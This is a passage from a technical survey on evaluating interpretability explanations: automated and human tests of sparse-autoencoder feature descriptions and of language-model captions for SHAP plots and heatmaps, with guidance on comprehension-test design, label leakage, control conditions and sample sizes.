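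At layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, the judge chose correctly for 69% of Neuronpedia's default descriptions and 76% of SAEExplainer's. At layer 22 of Gemma 2 27B, it chose correctly for only 33% of the default descriptions, no better than guessing, and for no more than 40% with any of the five methods. A description based on inputs may therefore predict a feature's effect well in one layer but not in another.

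Steering can also correct a description of what activates a feature. Images that activate a feature often have several things in common, and the explainer may pick the wrong one. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) gave a vision-language model a blank white image, added a feature's direction inside its image encoder, and asked it what it saw. For one feature, the standard method had produced "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms". With steering, the model described only branches and berries.

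Ferrando and colleagues then examined the 300 features on which the two methods differed most in one automated test. With heatmaps drawn over the example images, the descriptions for one of their models named an animal instead of the background in 125 cases. When the researchers covered the inactive parts of the images instead, the descriptions made this mistake in 19 cases. These are not typical error rates, because the researchers selected extreme cases. Steering alone did worse than example images on most of their automated measures, and combining the two did best.

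### Helping people diagnose bad descriptions

A low score does not show what went wrong. The description may be poor, or the feature may have no clear meaning. DECODE is a visual tool that helps researchers tell these problems apart by assigning each feature one of five diagnoses:

| Diagnosis | What the researcher finds | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide one concept arbitrarily | Retrain the SAE |
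| Well explained | The descriptions match the activating texts | Keep the feature |
| Missed syntax | The descriptions omit a shared word form | Rewrite the description |
| Missed context | The descriptions omit a shared topic or tone | Rewrite the description |
| Noisy activation | The texts have no common pattern | Discard the feature or retrain the SAE |

The researcher first compares features with similar directions side by side. For each remaining feature, the tool shows the activating texts, descriptions written by three language models, the phrases the models agree on, and the scores. The researcher labels a few features, and a classifier extends the labels to the rest.

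Kim and colleagues tried DECODE with three interpretability researchers on 16,384 features from Gemma 2 9B. In about two hours, each researcher gave 85 to 106 features a final diagnosis by hand. For comparison, a member of the DECODE team labelled 233 features with help from Claude Opus 4.8, without seeing the experts' labels. These reference labels reflect one person's understanding of the categories, so an expert who disagrees with them is not always wrong.

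Simple score thresholds identified 10% of the noisy features in the reference set and passed 58% of them as well explained. The experts' sessions, which combined their own labels with the classifier's, identified 67% to 87% of the noisy features. But the experts were stricter, recognising 55% to 75% of the well-explained features, compared with 84% for the thresholds.

Kim and colleagues summarised results across all five diagnoses with macro-F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms and weights rare and common categories equally. The thresholds scored 0.36 and the individual sessions 0.37 to 0.41. Pooling the three sessions raised the score to 0.62. Most of the gain came from replacing the classifier's labels, which scored below 0.30, with labels that another expert had assigned by hand. Each expert's own labels scored 0.60 to 0.65, so the pooled result is not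 evidence that three people judge a feature much better than one.

The study had no group with an ordinary dashboard, so it cannot show how much DECODE itself helped. Its results do suggest that reading a description before the examples may mislead people. One expert looked at the phrases on which the three models agreed before reading the texts. For one feature, the phrase was "missing", and the expert found few matches and rejected the descriptions. The expert later found paraphrases such as "citation omitted" and reversed the decision. The same thing happened with two other features. The two experts who read the texts first made no such reversals. Three people are too few to establish that reading order made the difference, but putting a description below its examples takes no extra effort.

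### Can people use the descriptions?

Most scores measure whether a language model can use a description. He and colleagues also tested people. For each of 50 features, three annotators read a description and two texts on similar subjects. They had to pick the text that strongly activated the feature; the other did not activate it at all. Guessing would give each annotator 25 correct answers on average.

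| Source of the description | Average correct out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Neuronpedia's default | 31.00 |
| Activation Oracles | 31.67 |
| GPT-5 | 37.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.67 |
| SAEExplainer | 43.67 |

Activation Oracles are language models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. The comparison used only 50 features, so the three-point gap between SAEExplainer and Claude could easily be due to chance, but the 12-point gap between SAEExplainer and the two lowest results is probably real. Neuronpedia's default descriptions, which many auditors will encounter first, were right 62% of the time in a test where random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

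Chiaburu and colleagues tested two visual features, one for branches and one for water. They asked 16 people to study images that activated a feature, describe the concept, and predict the feature's activity in other images. Most people found the right concept but had more trouble predicting the activity. Their average simulation scores were 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water, compared with 0.66 and 0.88 for a Gemma model that worked from captions.

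Across 14 images, human and model scores had a correlation of 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). This is weak support for using the model's score in place of a human test. Another six images did not activate the feature, and seven people recognised all or nearly all of these as inactive. Those seven had written more detailed descriptions than the others. Detail may help people recognise when a feature will be inactive, but people who looked more carefully may simply have done both tasks better.

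Examples can work well without any description. In 2020, Judy Borowski and colleagues showed people images that strongly activated a unit of an image classifier and asked which of two new images would also activate it. People chose correctly 92% of the time after seeing natural images and 82% after seeing synthetic images made to activate the unit. These results can't be compared with those for SAEExplainer, because its annotators read texts and had to reject a close alternative.

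None of these tests shows whether a description adds anything to the examples beside it. He and colleagues compared descriptions with each other, Chiaburu and colleagues had people write their own, and Borowski and colleagues used no descriptions. In DECODE, everybody had both the examples and the descriptions. To test this, researchers could give some people the examples, some the description and some both, then ask them all about the same new texts.

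A good description might point out a pattern that the reader had overlooked, but it might also stop the reader from looking for another one, as seems to have happened with "missing". Even if descriptions add nothing on the dashboard, auditors still need them to search through millions of features.

### What a description should state

A label such as "apologies for late payment" is suitable for search. On the dashboard, there is room for the details that a label leaves out. An entry for the same invented feature might contain this:

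| Part | Example | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Firing conditions | Active on "sorry" and "apologies" when a payment is late, but not when a person is late | Weak and strong activating texts, plus near misses |
| Known misses | Inactive on 3 of 10 new apologies for late payment, all about tax | New texts that resemble the activating ones |
| Effect on output | Amplifying it makes the model write about inconvenience and delay | Steering, compared with random features |
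| Similar features | Another feature, "late tax payments", is active on the three missed texts | Features with overlapping activity or similar directions |
| Score | 80% balanced accuracy on 5 activating and 5 random texts | A detection test |

The near misses show whether "late payment" belongs in the label. The three tax texts suggest absorption, so an auditor looking for apologies of this kind should monitor both features. The score should appear with a description of its test set, because 80% on random texts is a much weaker result than 80% on apologies for other things.

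Most dashboards will lack some of this information, because steering millions of features and writing new texts for them takes a lot of computation. A researcher can run these tests only on the features that matter to an audit, and should mark the other entries "not tested" so that nobody takes a blank under "known misses" to mean there are none.

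## Designing a comprehension test

A caption can describe its display accurately and still teach the reader nothing. To find out whether it helps, researchers have to ask questions with known answers and compare the responses of readers with and without the caption. The choice of questions matters because readers can answer easy ones by copying a number from the text.

### Five measures on one plot

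The table applies five measures to the loan applicant's waterfall plot, which runs from 0.60 to 0.56, with income contributing −0.17 and years in the job +0.13. The measures are listed from the weakest evidence for an audit to the strongest.

| Measure | Sample question | Source of the right answer | What a correct answer proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | "How well do you understand this model, from 1 to 5?" | None | Nothing, since no answer is wrong |
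| Question about the display | "Did this applicant's details, taken together, raise or lower the output, and by how much?" | The plot (lowered it by 0.04) | The reader can extract information from the plot or its caption |
| Simulation task | "Another applicant has the same income but started a new job last month. Will the output be above 0.50?" | Running the model on that applicant | The reader can apply what they learned to a new case |
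| Changed input | "If this applicant had only one year in the job, would the output rise, fall or stay within 0.02?" | Running the model on the edited application | The reader can predict the effect of a specific change |
| Planted fault | "We may have tampered with the training data. If so, which input feature did we alter?" | The testers' own records | The reader can find a fault of this type |

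One correct answer may be luck, so each measure needs several questions. A question about the display should cover something the caption leaves out, such as which of two small bars is longer, because otherwise it tests only whether people read the caption.

For the simulation task, readers need more than one plot, because seeing a single applicant gives them little basis for predicting the model's output for the next. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, call this task forward simulation. They use counterfactual simulation for predicting the output when an input is changed, which is closer to an auditor's work. For example, an auditor who suspects discrimination wants to know how the output changes if only the applicant's sex changes.

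SHAP plots often lack the information needed to answer a question, so the test should offer "the plot does not show this" as an answer. But if readers can choose that answer without penalty, a caption that applies to very few cases will seem very effective, which is why Hase and Bansal required a prediction every time. The test can record that choice and then ask for a best guess anyway.

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) tested free-text rationales by having readers predict the model's answers to related questions, and let them skip any question the rationale didn't settle. For example, GPT-4 answered "yes" when asked whether it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca, and explained that people in Morocco seldom eat pork. A reader would expect another "yes" for pork belly, but GPT-4 answered "no". Chen and colleagues define precision as the share of predictions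 that match the model's actual answers, leaving out skipped questions. If a loan caption lets readers predict the effect of six changes out of ten, and they are right about four, its precision is 67% and it covers 60% of the changes. A study should report both figures.

A chat model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so the answer key for a test about it takes more work. In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent edited prompts and compared 30 responses to each version. Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the agent replaced the parameter names "max" and "min" with neutral ones. An edit counted as changing a behaviour if it moved the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if it moved the rate by at most 15 points. The agent had thought the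 edits without an effect were promising, so they were plausible wrong answers. AI agents took this test, but human auditors could too.

A planted-fault test must include models without faults, because someone who reports a fault in every model will find all the planted ones. The test also covers only the faults the testers thought of. Karvonen and colleagues found that tools that helped uncover planted behaviours did not help predict natural ones, so success with planted faults may not carry over to real audits.

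Someone who predicts an AI's outputs well may still be unable to explain them in an audit report. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, showed people curves overlaid with a heatmap and asked which of two labels a simulated AI would give. The AI looked for a peak or a valley in one part of the curve. Of the 51 people whose heatmaps marked exactly the right part, 23 predicted at least 16 of 20 labels correctly, but only 12 of those 23 could name the pattern. Adding a short written question about the pattern to a prediction test would reveal this gap, though some people may understand a pattern they cannot put into words.

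### Ratings and performance

People's ratings of how well they understand a display are easy to collect, but they can replace a comprehension test only if higher ratings go with better performance. Hase and Bansal tested this with trained undergraduates, who rated from 1 to 7 whether each explanation showed why the model had made its prediction, and then predicted the model's output for an edited input. Raising the rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in correct answers of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points for film reviews, and between −2.6 and +5.3 for data on people's incomes. These intervals allow for a small relationship, but not one strong enough for ratings to replace the test.

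Baer and colleagues found that the relationship depends on the display. They shifted some heatmaps sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of the marked area covered the part that mattered.

| Overlap with the right part | Labels predicted correctly | Agreed that they understood the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 59% |
| 70% | 54.4% | 40% |
| 55% | 52.5% | 37% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so more than a third of the people with the worst heatmaps felt they understood an AI they could hardly predict. With correct heatmaps, the correlations between five ratings and accuracy ranged from 0.28 to 0.43. At 85% overlap and below, the correlations were mostly near zero. An auditor who doesn't know whether a display is faithful therefore has little reason to rely on a feeling of understanding.

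Ratings can also fail to reflect a real improvement. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), useful explanations significantly raised people's scores, but a closing survey found no significant difference between useful explanations, empty ones and none at all. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reports only a weak correlation between satisfaction and test results in a task about Social Security, a subject people knew little about. Similarly, Chen and colleagues found that the precision of rationales was unrelated to how plausible people found them.

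Ratings are still worth collecting because they show whether people would want to use a caption. A confidence rating beside each answer can also identify readers who are sure but wrong.

### Prediction on new cases

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) provides a good model for the simulation task. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images, each with the classifier's output, and then predicted its output for seven new ones. Some participants saw a heatmap with each image they studied, and others saw none. Nobody saw heatmaps while making predictions, so participants could only use what they had learned about the classifier.

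Each participant worked in one condition only, with about 30 people per condition. Colin and colleagues divided the accuracy of people who had studied with heatmaps by the accuracy of people who had studied without them:

$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{P(\text{correct after } K \text{ examples with explanations})}{P(\text{correct after } K \text{ examples without explanations})}$$

One of their classifiers separated huskies from wolves using the background, such as snow, instead of the animal. After the first five images, people who had studied GradCAM heatmaps correctly predicted 77.6% of its outputs, compared with 55.7% for people without heatmaps, a ratio of 1.39. Over all three rounds the ratio was 1.34. A study should report the percentages as well as the ratio, because if people already scored 90% without help, even perfect scores with help would give a ratio of only 1.11.

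The husky classifier also suits an audit test because it has a known fault. Participants saw equal numbers of images that it classified correctly and incorrectly. Otherwise, they could have scored well by identifying the animal and assuming that the classifier agreed. On a third task, with two species of fox, none of the six heatmap methods significantly improved predictions. Testing only the husky classifier would have made heatmaps look more generally useful than they are.

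Another group saw heatmaps that marked eye-catching areas without using the classifier. Their ratios were 0.95 for the huskies, 1.02 for a task with leaves and 0.94 for the foxes, so having an extra picture did not explain the gains. A caption study needs a similar control.

Hiding the explanations during the test makes it partly a test of memory. Hase and Bansal's participants had to put the examples away, and some found it hard to remember what they had learned. Colin and colleagues let people look back at the training images, and *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) alternated training with testing.

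Keeping explanations visible during the test can change how people work. Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, asked people with machine-learning experience which of two image classifiers was more likely to be right. One had learned from wrong labels and detected cars instead of buses and trains. Without heatmaps, people chose correctly 67.8% of the time. With heatmaps from SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, they chose correctly 80.0% of the time when they saw the heatmaps only in training and 48.9% when they also saw them in the test. The sample was small, and neither figure differed significantly from 67.8% after correction for multiple comparisons. People who had heatmaps in the test more often described reading each map in isolation and seldom mentioned comparing an image with similar examples.

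Auditors normally have the caption in front of them, so a test should leave it visible for questions about the display and about changed inputs. The caption should be removed when measuring what auditors have learned about the model.

### Four conditions

A caption study needs at least four groups, who see the display alone, the caption alone, both together, or the display with an empty caption. An empty caption is fluent text of the same length that contains no information from the display. For the loan applicant, it might begin:

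> The bank's model combined several details of this application into a predicted chance of approval. Some details can matter more than others.

This fourth group is needed because people comply more readily with a request that comes with a reason, even a meaningless one, as Ellen Langer and colleagues showed in 1978. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) found that most studies compared explanations only with no explanation, and describes a proposal to use meaningless reasons as the baseline.

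| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Both, against display alone | The total effect of adding the caption, including any effect of having more to read |
| Both, against display with empty caption | The effect of the information in the caption |
| Display with empty caption, against display alone | The effect of fluent text as such |
| Both, against caption alone | What the display adds for somebody who has the caption |
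| Caption alone, against display alone | Which of the two is more informative by itself |

Suppose people answer 60% of the questions correctly with the plot alone, 61% with the plot and an empty caption, 75% with the plot and the real caption, and 74% with the real caption alone. The caption's information helps, but the plot adds almost nothing to it. Readers may have stopped looking at the plot, in which case they would not notice a caption that gives the wrong sign. Giving a fifth group the plot and captions with a planted error would show whether readers notice such mistakes.

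It is hard to write a caption that tells the reader nothing. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) instead used captions from the wrong case. It took captions for forecasts of a household's electricity use in 60 different weeks and shuffled them so that no week kept its own. Shuffled captions match the real ones in style and length, but they are wrong rather than empty, so a reader who trusts them may do worse than with no caption. The experiment used language models in place of human readers, and their accuracy was about the same with real and shuffled captions.

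Researchers can also test the loan caption's fixed sentences separately from the applicant's figures. If the fixed sentences alone produce the whole gain, the bank doesn't need a new caption for each plot.

Lukassen and colleagues deliberately left out a caption-only condition because their captions repeated SHAP values and accuracy figures, so that group would still have seen the data it was meant to go without. That was reasonable for their question of what a caption adds to data the reader already has. An auditor also needs to know whether people can do without the display, which can only be tested with a caption-only group.

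### When the text gives away the answer

Label leakage occurs when an explanation reveals the output that the reader is supposed to predict. The loan caption does this by giving the final number, 0.56. The plot also reveals the answer, so removing the number only from the caption would put the captioned group at a disadvantage.

*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced a way to detect whether an explanation gives away the output. A simulator, which can be a person or a language model, tries to predict the output from the input alone, from the explanation alone and from both. If the explanation alone is enough to predict the output, it leaks. By this test, about 85% of human-written explanations leaked in one dataset and 97% in another. Leaking is normal in a good explanation, but it makes a simple accuracy score useless.

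Their adjusted score measures the improvement separately for explanations that leak and explanations that do not, and then averages the two:

$$\text{LAS} = \frac{1}{2}(\text{LAS}_0 + \text{LAS}_1)$$

LAS<sub>0</sub> is the gain in accuracy from adding a non-leaking explanation to the input, and LAS<sub>1</sub> is the gain from adding a leaking one. Suppose that 80 of 100 captions leak. Those captions raise readers' correct predictions from 56 to 80, a gain of 30 percentage points. The other 20 lower them from 12 to 11, a loss of 5 points. Overall accuracy rises 23 points, from 68% to 91%, but the adjusted score, which is the unweighted mean of LAS<sub>0</sub> and LAS<sub>1</sub>, is only 12.5.

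Even 12.5 may overstate the benefit, since the 30-point gain in the leaking group may come entirely from copying. A study should report the gains for the leaking and non-leaking groups separately. In one experiment by Hase and colleagues, the simulator predicted 93.7% of a model's outputs when given the model's explanations, but the score adjusted for leakage was −15.8. Whether an explanation gave away the answer was also the best predictor of how highly crowdworkers rated it.

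It is better to remove leakage than to adjust for it. Researchers can do so in four steps:

1. Ask about cases other than the explained ones, as Hase and Bansal did in their forward test.
2. If the question has to concern the explained case, remove the output from the plot and the caption alike.
3. Give the captions and questions, without the displays, to a few people or a language model. If they can predict the output of the explained case, rewrite the captions or the questions.
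4. Balance the answers. Hase and Bansal chose edits so that half of them changed the model's output, which meant that always answering "no change" would score only 50%.

### One condition per person, or several

In a within-person design, each participant works both with and without captions. This removes differences in ability from the comparison, so the study needs fewer people. In a between-person design, each participant works either with captions or without them.

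Truss and colleagues used a within-person design for their ratings. All 128 participants saw the same seven displays twice, once with captions and once without, in random order. This design is vulnerable to carry-over, because somebody who learns from a caption that blue marks areas of little influence will remember it when the caption is gone. That raises the ratings without captions and makes the caption look less useful than it was. Contrast can have the opposite effect if people who first struggled with the bare display rate the captions generously out of relief.

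Random order balances fatigue and practice, but it does not remove carry-over that differs between the conditions. Truss and colleagues acknowledged that their design could not separate this carry-over from the effect of the captions, and also analyzed the first round alone. That analysis compares different people, so it loses much of the advantage of testing everybody twice. Mohseni, Block and Ragan (2021) observe in *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations* that people cannot unlearn what they have seen before taking part in another round.

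Hase and Bansal always tested people first without explanations and then with them, on the same cases, so some of the improvement could come from practice. A control group that took the test twice without explanations would have shown how much. Since a caption is meant to teach, the between-person design is usually the better choice for a comprehension test.

Either way, each person normally answers several questions, and those answers are related. A thousand answers from 50 people are worth less than a thousand answers from a thousand people. A mixed-effects model allows for this by giving each person and each question a separate adjustment:

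$$\operatorname{logit} P(\text{correct}_{ij}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{caption}_{ij} + u_i + v_j$$

Here *u<sub>i</sub>* is the ability of person *i*, *v<sub>j</sub>* is the easiness of question *j*, and *β*<sub>1</sub> is the effect of the caption. The logit turns a probability into log-odds, which keeps predicted probabilities between 0 and 1. The adjustment for questions also affects how far the result generalises. Truss and colleagues treated their seven displays as fixed, so their estimate applies only to those seven. A claim about displays in general would need a larger sample.

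### Participants and attention

Few studies test auditors. Truss and colleagues excluded people with doctorates to avoid specialists, and Baer and colleagues recruited crowdworkers with a bachelor's degree. Hase and Bansal's 32 undergraduates had taken a course in computer science or statistics and passed a screening test. Students like these are a reasonable substitute for new model validators, who understand probabilities but may never have seen a SHAP plot, though a poor one for someone who has validated loan models for ten years and knows what a suspicious model looks like.

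When auditors are scarce, researchers can run the main test on people with similar training and give the same questions to a smaller number of auditors. If the auditors already score 90% with the display alone, a large gain from captions in the main test is no reason to give auditors captions.

Online participants may not read the material. Truss and colleagues included two attention checks and an honesty question, and only 75 of their 128 participants passed all three. They kept everyone in the main analysis, as planned, and repeated it with the 75. Removing people after they have seen the captions can make the groups no longer comparable, because a long caption may itself cause more people to lose concentration and fail the checks. Baer and colleagues avoided this problem by removing people before assigning anyone to a group, if they had failed a comprehension check twice.

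Language models can take the test first, as a pilot. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) describes training an algorithm to do the readers' task from the explanations. If the algorithm fails, the explanations probably lack the needed information, and there is little point in recruiting people. If it succeeds, people may still fail. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other, but in the leakage study by Hase and colleagues, the item-by-item scores of people and an older language model correlated at only 0.29.

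### How many people

Suppose that 60% of people can answer a question about the loan plot with the display alone, and researchers want to detect a rise to 75% with a caption. Each person answers one question. The researchers use a two-sided test at the 5% level and want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result if the rise is real. The number of people per group is

$$n = \frac{\left[1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right]^2}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

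With *p*<sub>1</sub> = 0.60, *p*<sub>2</sub> = 0.75 and their average *p̄* = 0.675, the numerator is about 3.42 and the denominator is 0.0225, so each group needs about 152 people. Four conditions need 608 people in total. Detecting a rise half as large, from 60% to 67.5%, takes about 644 people per group.

Asking each person more questions reduces the number of people needed, but answers from the same person tend to be correlated, which limits the reduction. If each person answers *m* questions and any two of their answers have a correlation of *ρ*, the required number of answers grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. With ten questions and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8. Each group then needs 426 answers, or 43 people, instead of the 16 it would need if the answers were independent.

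These calculations depend on guesses about how much accuracy will vary. Baer and colleagues planned for about 50 people per group with 20 test answers each, which should have been enough to detect a difference of 8.6 points in a one-sided test. But accuracy among people with correct heatmaps varied more than they expected. Accuracy with 85% overlap was 6.6 points lower than with full overlap, and the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 14.8 points to a rise of 1.7. They rightly called this result inconclusive. To claim that a caption makes no real difference, researchers have to choose the smallest difference that would matter, such as 10 points, and show that the data rule it out.

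It also helps to include a condition that should produce a large effect, to check that the test can detect one. When Chen and colleagues made a model justify the answer it had rejected, precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so their test could tell good rationales from bad ones. Im and colleagues designed heatmaps that almost revealed the answer, but even these did not significantly improve people's choices. Their failure to find a benefit from ordinary heatmaps is therefore weak evidence that no benefit exists.

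### A checklist for published studies

1. **Outcome.** Look for questions with known answers. If the study has only ratings, its result concerns perceived understanding.
2. **Answer key.** For predictions, the right answer is what the model actually outputs, even when the model is wrong.
3. **Leakage.** Try to answer the sample questions from the caption alone. If you can, the score may reflect copying.
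4. **Guessing.** Find the score that people would get by chance, by always giving the same answer, or by assuming that the model is right.
5. **Controls.** A comparison with the display alone measures the whole effect of adding text. Only an empty caption of similar length can separate out the effect of its information.
6. **Order.** If the same people saw both conditions, check whether the result holds in the first round.
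7. **Exclusions.** Compare the number of people recruited with the number analysed, and see whether the researchers set the rules beforehand.
8. **Analysis.** Repeated answers from one person should not count as independent, and a general claim needs more than a handful of displays.
9. **Size.** Read the confidence interval before accepting "no effect", and check whether the researchers allowed for the number of comparisons they made.
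10. **Readers and task.** Ask how close the participants and their questions are to your own audit. A gain in reading bars does not mean that anyone will find a fault.

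## Whether captions improve understanding of attribution displays

People usually feel that they understand an attribution map or a SHAP plot better when it comes with text, but few experiments have tested whether they do. Most studies that put a caption beside a display collected only ratings, and most that asked questions with known answers replaced the display with text. An auditor normally has both, so a bank deciding whether to caption its plots has to infer the answer from the two kinds of study.

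### Ratings with text beside the display

In the largest of the studies that used only ratings, Truss and colleagues showed 128 people seven displays with and without captions by GPT-5.6 Sol. The displays included a heatmap over the words of a biography, a SHAP plot of one patient's risk of death and a heatmap of a circuit board. After each display, people rated their agreement with two statements from 1 to 5. The average for "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 without captions to 3.96 with them, and the average for trust in the prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01.

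The 95% confidence interval for the gain in perceived understanding is 0.27 to 0.43, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. It appeared for every display and was largest for the circuit board (0.53) and a SHAP beeswarm plot (0.41), the two displays people had found hardest to understand without text. It was smallest for the biography (0.19), where ratings were already high.

The version without captions named the display but didn't explain how to read it, so captions had a lot to add in this experiment. The feature labels were copied unchanged from the original studies, whether or not an outsider could understand them. A legend and some readable labels might have produced much of the same gain. The comparison shows that people prefer an explained plot to an unexplained one, but it doesn't show that each plot needs its own text from a language model.

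The wording of the first statement is also a problem, because four of the seven displays covered a single case, and a heatmap of one circuit board cannot show how the model works in general. So a caption gave careful readers of these displays little reason to agree more strongly. Yet captions raised agreement about as much for single-case displays (0.36) as for displays of a model's overall behaviour (0.32). Part of the increase may therefore come from readers mistakenly treating one case as a general rule.

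Truss and colleagues had run the same experiment a year earlier with 63 other people and captions by the much older GPT-4o, and perceived understanding rose by 0.43. This suggests that ratings depend more on having an explanation than on how good it is, but the samples differ, so it does not prove that the older captions were just as good. In the main study, people who rated the captions as more helpful did not gain more from them (a correlation of −0.01). The researchers accept that a logical-sounding text can create an illusion of understanding, and that they cannot distinguish this from real comprehension using their data.

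Readers who seldom used interpretability tools gained the most, perhaps because captions supply knowledge that experienced readers already have. But frequent users also gave higher ratings overall, which left them less room to rise on a five-point scale. The self-reports of tool use are also doubtful, because almost 60% of this online sample claimed to use such tools at least once a week, and many of them may have been thinking of ordinary chatbots.

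*ContextualSHAP* reports a much smaller study of a model that detects liver disease from blood tests. Five lay readers and two doctors rated three versions of its SHAP plots on the same five-point scale:

| Version | Lay readers | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Plot alone | 1.55 | 3.25 |
| Plot with generic text | 2.64 | 3.90 |
| Plot with text adapted to the model and reader | 3.28 | 4.20 |

The lay readers started near the bottom of the scale and ended only a little above its midpoint. The adapted text also told them what each liver enzyme does and sometimes suggested a cause, such as alcohol, so they may have felt better informed about the liver as well as the model. Some participants said it helped to read the text in their native language, which a captioning system can easily offer. The doctors' last increase, from 3.90 to 4.20, is a total of three points across ten answers.

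Given a choice, people tend to want both the text and the picture. Pourghasem (2025), in *Generating Natural Language Explanations for Deep Time Series Classification Models*, asked 12 people about a model that recognises activities such as walking and sitting from sensor data. Non-experts chose text and plots together as the most helpful option in 68% of their responses, and experts did so in 81% of theirs. Among non-experts, text alone (18%) was somewhat more popular than plots alone (10%).

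The same study gives a reason to be wary of ratings. Each participant judged text from a template and text from a language model. The nine non-experts rated the language model's text as significantly more faithful to the attribution scores, although the template's text was faithful by construction. The significance test treated 108 responses from nine people as independent, so it overstates the certainty. Even so, people seem to have rated the clearer text as more accurate, so optimising a captioning system for such ratings would not reward it for reporting the scores correctly.

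Participants' comments show a similar preference. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), which studied explanations for a system that identifies fake reviews, people liked explanations in sentences and often criticised highlighted words. One complained of not knowing "what is a reason between all that highlight". That fairly describes a heatmap without a key, but it doesn't show that the people who preferred sentences could predict the system any better.

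### Text in place of the display

Martens and colleagues tested comprehension by asking 68 lay people to act as bank employees and answer questions about a model's credit assessments. Each person answered four questions using stories that GPT-4 had written from SHAP values, and the same four questions using SHAP plots.

| Question | Correct with story | Correct with plot |
|---|---|---|
| Which one-sentence summary best explains this assessment? | 83.8% | 33.8% |
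| How would the decision probably change if two features rose or fell? | 64.7% | 48.5% |
| Which statement matches the story or plot? | 67.6% | 61.7% |
| Would you grant the credit? (share who agreed with the model) | 44.1% | 44.1% |

The 50-point gap on the first question is the most impressive result in this field, but the question favors stories. GPT-4 had instructions to end each story with a summary, so readers could compare one summary with another, while readers of the plot first had to turn bars and feature names into a sentence. A ready-made summary still helps somebody who needs to tell a customer the main reasons for a refusal, but it is less useful to an auditor who wants to know whether those reasons are good.

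Each of the eight questions concerned a different applicant, so the cases shown with plots may have been harder. The third question makes this more plausible. Like the first, it asked participants to match a statement to what they saw, and with plots they answered correctly 61.7% of the time. They could evidently read a SHAP plot to some extent, so the 33.8% on the first question may be partly due to that particular applicant or the summaries offered. Swapping the cases between stories and plots for half of the participants would have shown whether the choice of cases affected the results.

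SHAP values do not show what happens when a feature changes, although the second question, which concerns a changed input, seems closest to an auditor's work. Readers could answer it correctly by assuming that a feature which counted against the applicant would count less if it improved. A story about low savings encourages that assumption, which often holds for credit models. The result may therefore show that stories lead readers to make a sensible guess, which would be wrong for the unusual models an auditor is looking for.

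The evidence on this question is also weaker than the reported p-value of 0.029 suggests. That value comes from a one-sided test, which can detect only an advantage for stories. A two-sided test would give about 0.06. The original test also treated the answers as coming from two separate groups, but the same 68 people gave both sets. On the third question, the difference of 5.9 points could easily be due to chance (p = 0.237). The fourth question measures agreement with the model, but someone can understand a model and still refuse to lend.

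People's impressions of stories were again more favourable than their results. Most preferred stories to plots for speed (72.1%) and ease (79.0%). Yet participants took on average 10.6% longer to answer with a story than with a plot, a difference that was not significant.

No participant saw a story and its plot together, so the experiment did not test whether having both helps readers catch errors in the story. In the paper's example, the data list a loan applicant as renting, but GPT-4 wrote that the applicant lives "in their own house". It also described the 750 marks that the applicant wanted to borrow as a loan already taken out. A reader with only the story cannot catch either mistake, but one who also has the plot might.

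An older experiment by Feldhus and colleagues suggests that the benefit of text depends heavily on the task. Ten people with a background in computational linguistics predicted which label a classifier had given to film reviews and news items. They saw each review or news item with one explanation of the classifier's prediction.

| | Heatmap | Template text | GPT-3.5 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews: correct predictions | 90.8% | 87.5% | 94.1% |
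| Film reviews that the classifier got wrong | 74.5% | 63.9% | 84.7% |
| News: correct predictions | 79.8% | 79.5% | 77.6% |
| News that the classifier got wrong | 70.2% | 69.4% | 64.5% |
| Film reviews: ease of understanding (1 to 7) | 4.35 | 4.67 | 5.88 |
| News: ease of understanding (1 to 7) | 5.02 | 4.90 | 5.77 |

GPT-3.5's text did best on film reviews but slightly worse than heatmaps on news. With ten readers, a two-point gap is weak evidence about which format is better. The gaps were larger on misclassified texts, probably because of leaked answers.

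Feldhus and colleagues deleted the predicted label and similar words from GPT-3.5's captions. But the captions still expressed doubt about the prediction for 55% of the film reviews and 23% of the news items that the classifier got wrong. Film reviews have only two possible labels, so if a review is enthusiastic and the caption calls the classifier's decision puzzling, the predicted label must have been "negative". News items have four possible labels, so the same hint leaves three to choose from. GPT-3.5's advantage on film reviews may therefore reflect how easy its hints were to use, rather than how well it described the heatmap.

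The experiment also had no group that saw the texts without an explanation. Most film reviews are easy to classify, and people could have scored well by reading the review and assuming the classifier agreed. So the study compares three formats, but it cannot show that any of them taught readers something about the classifier.

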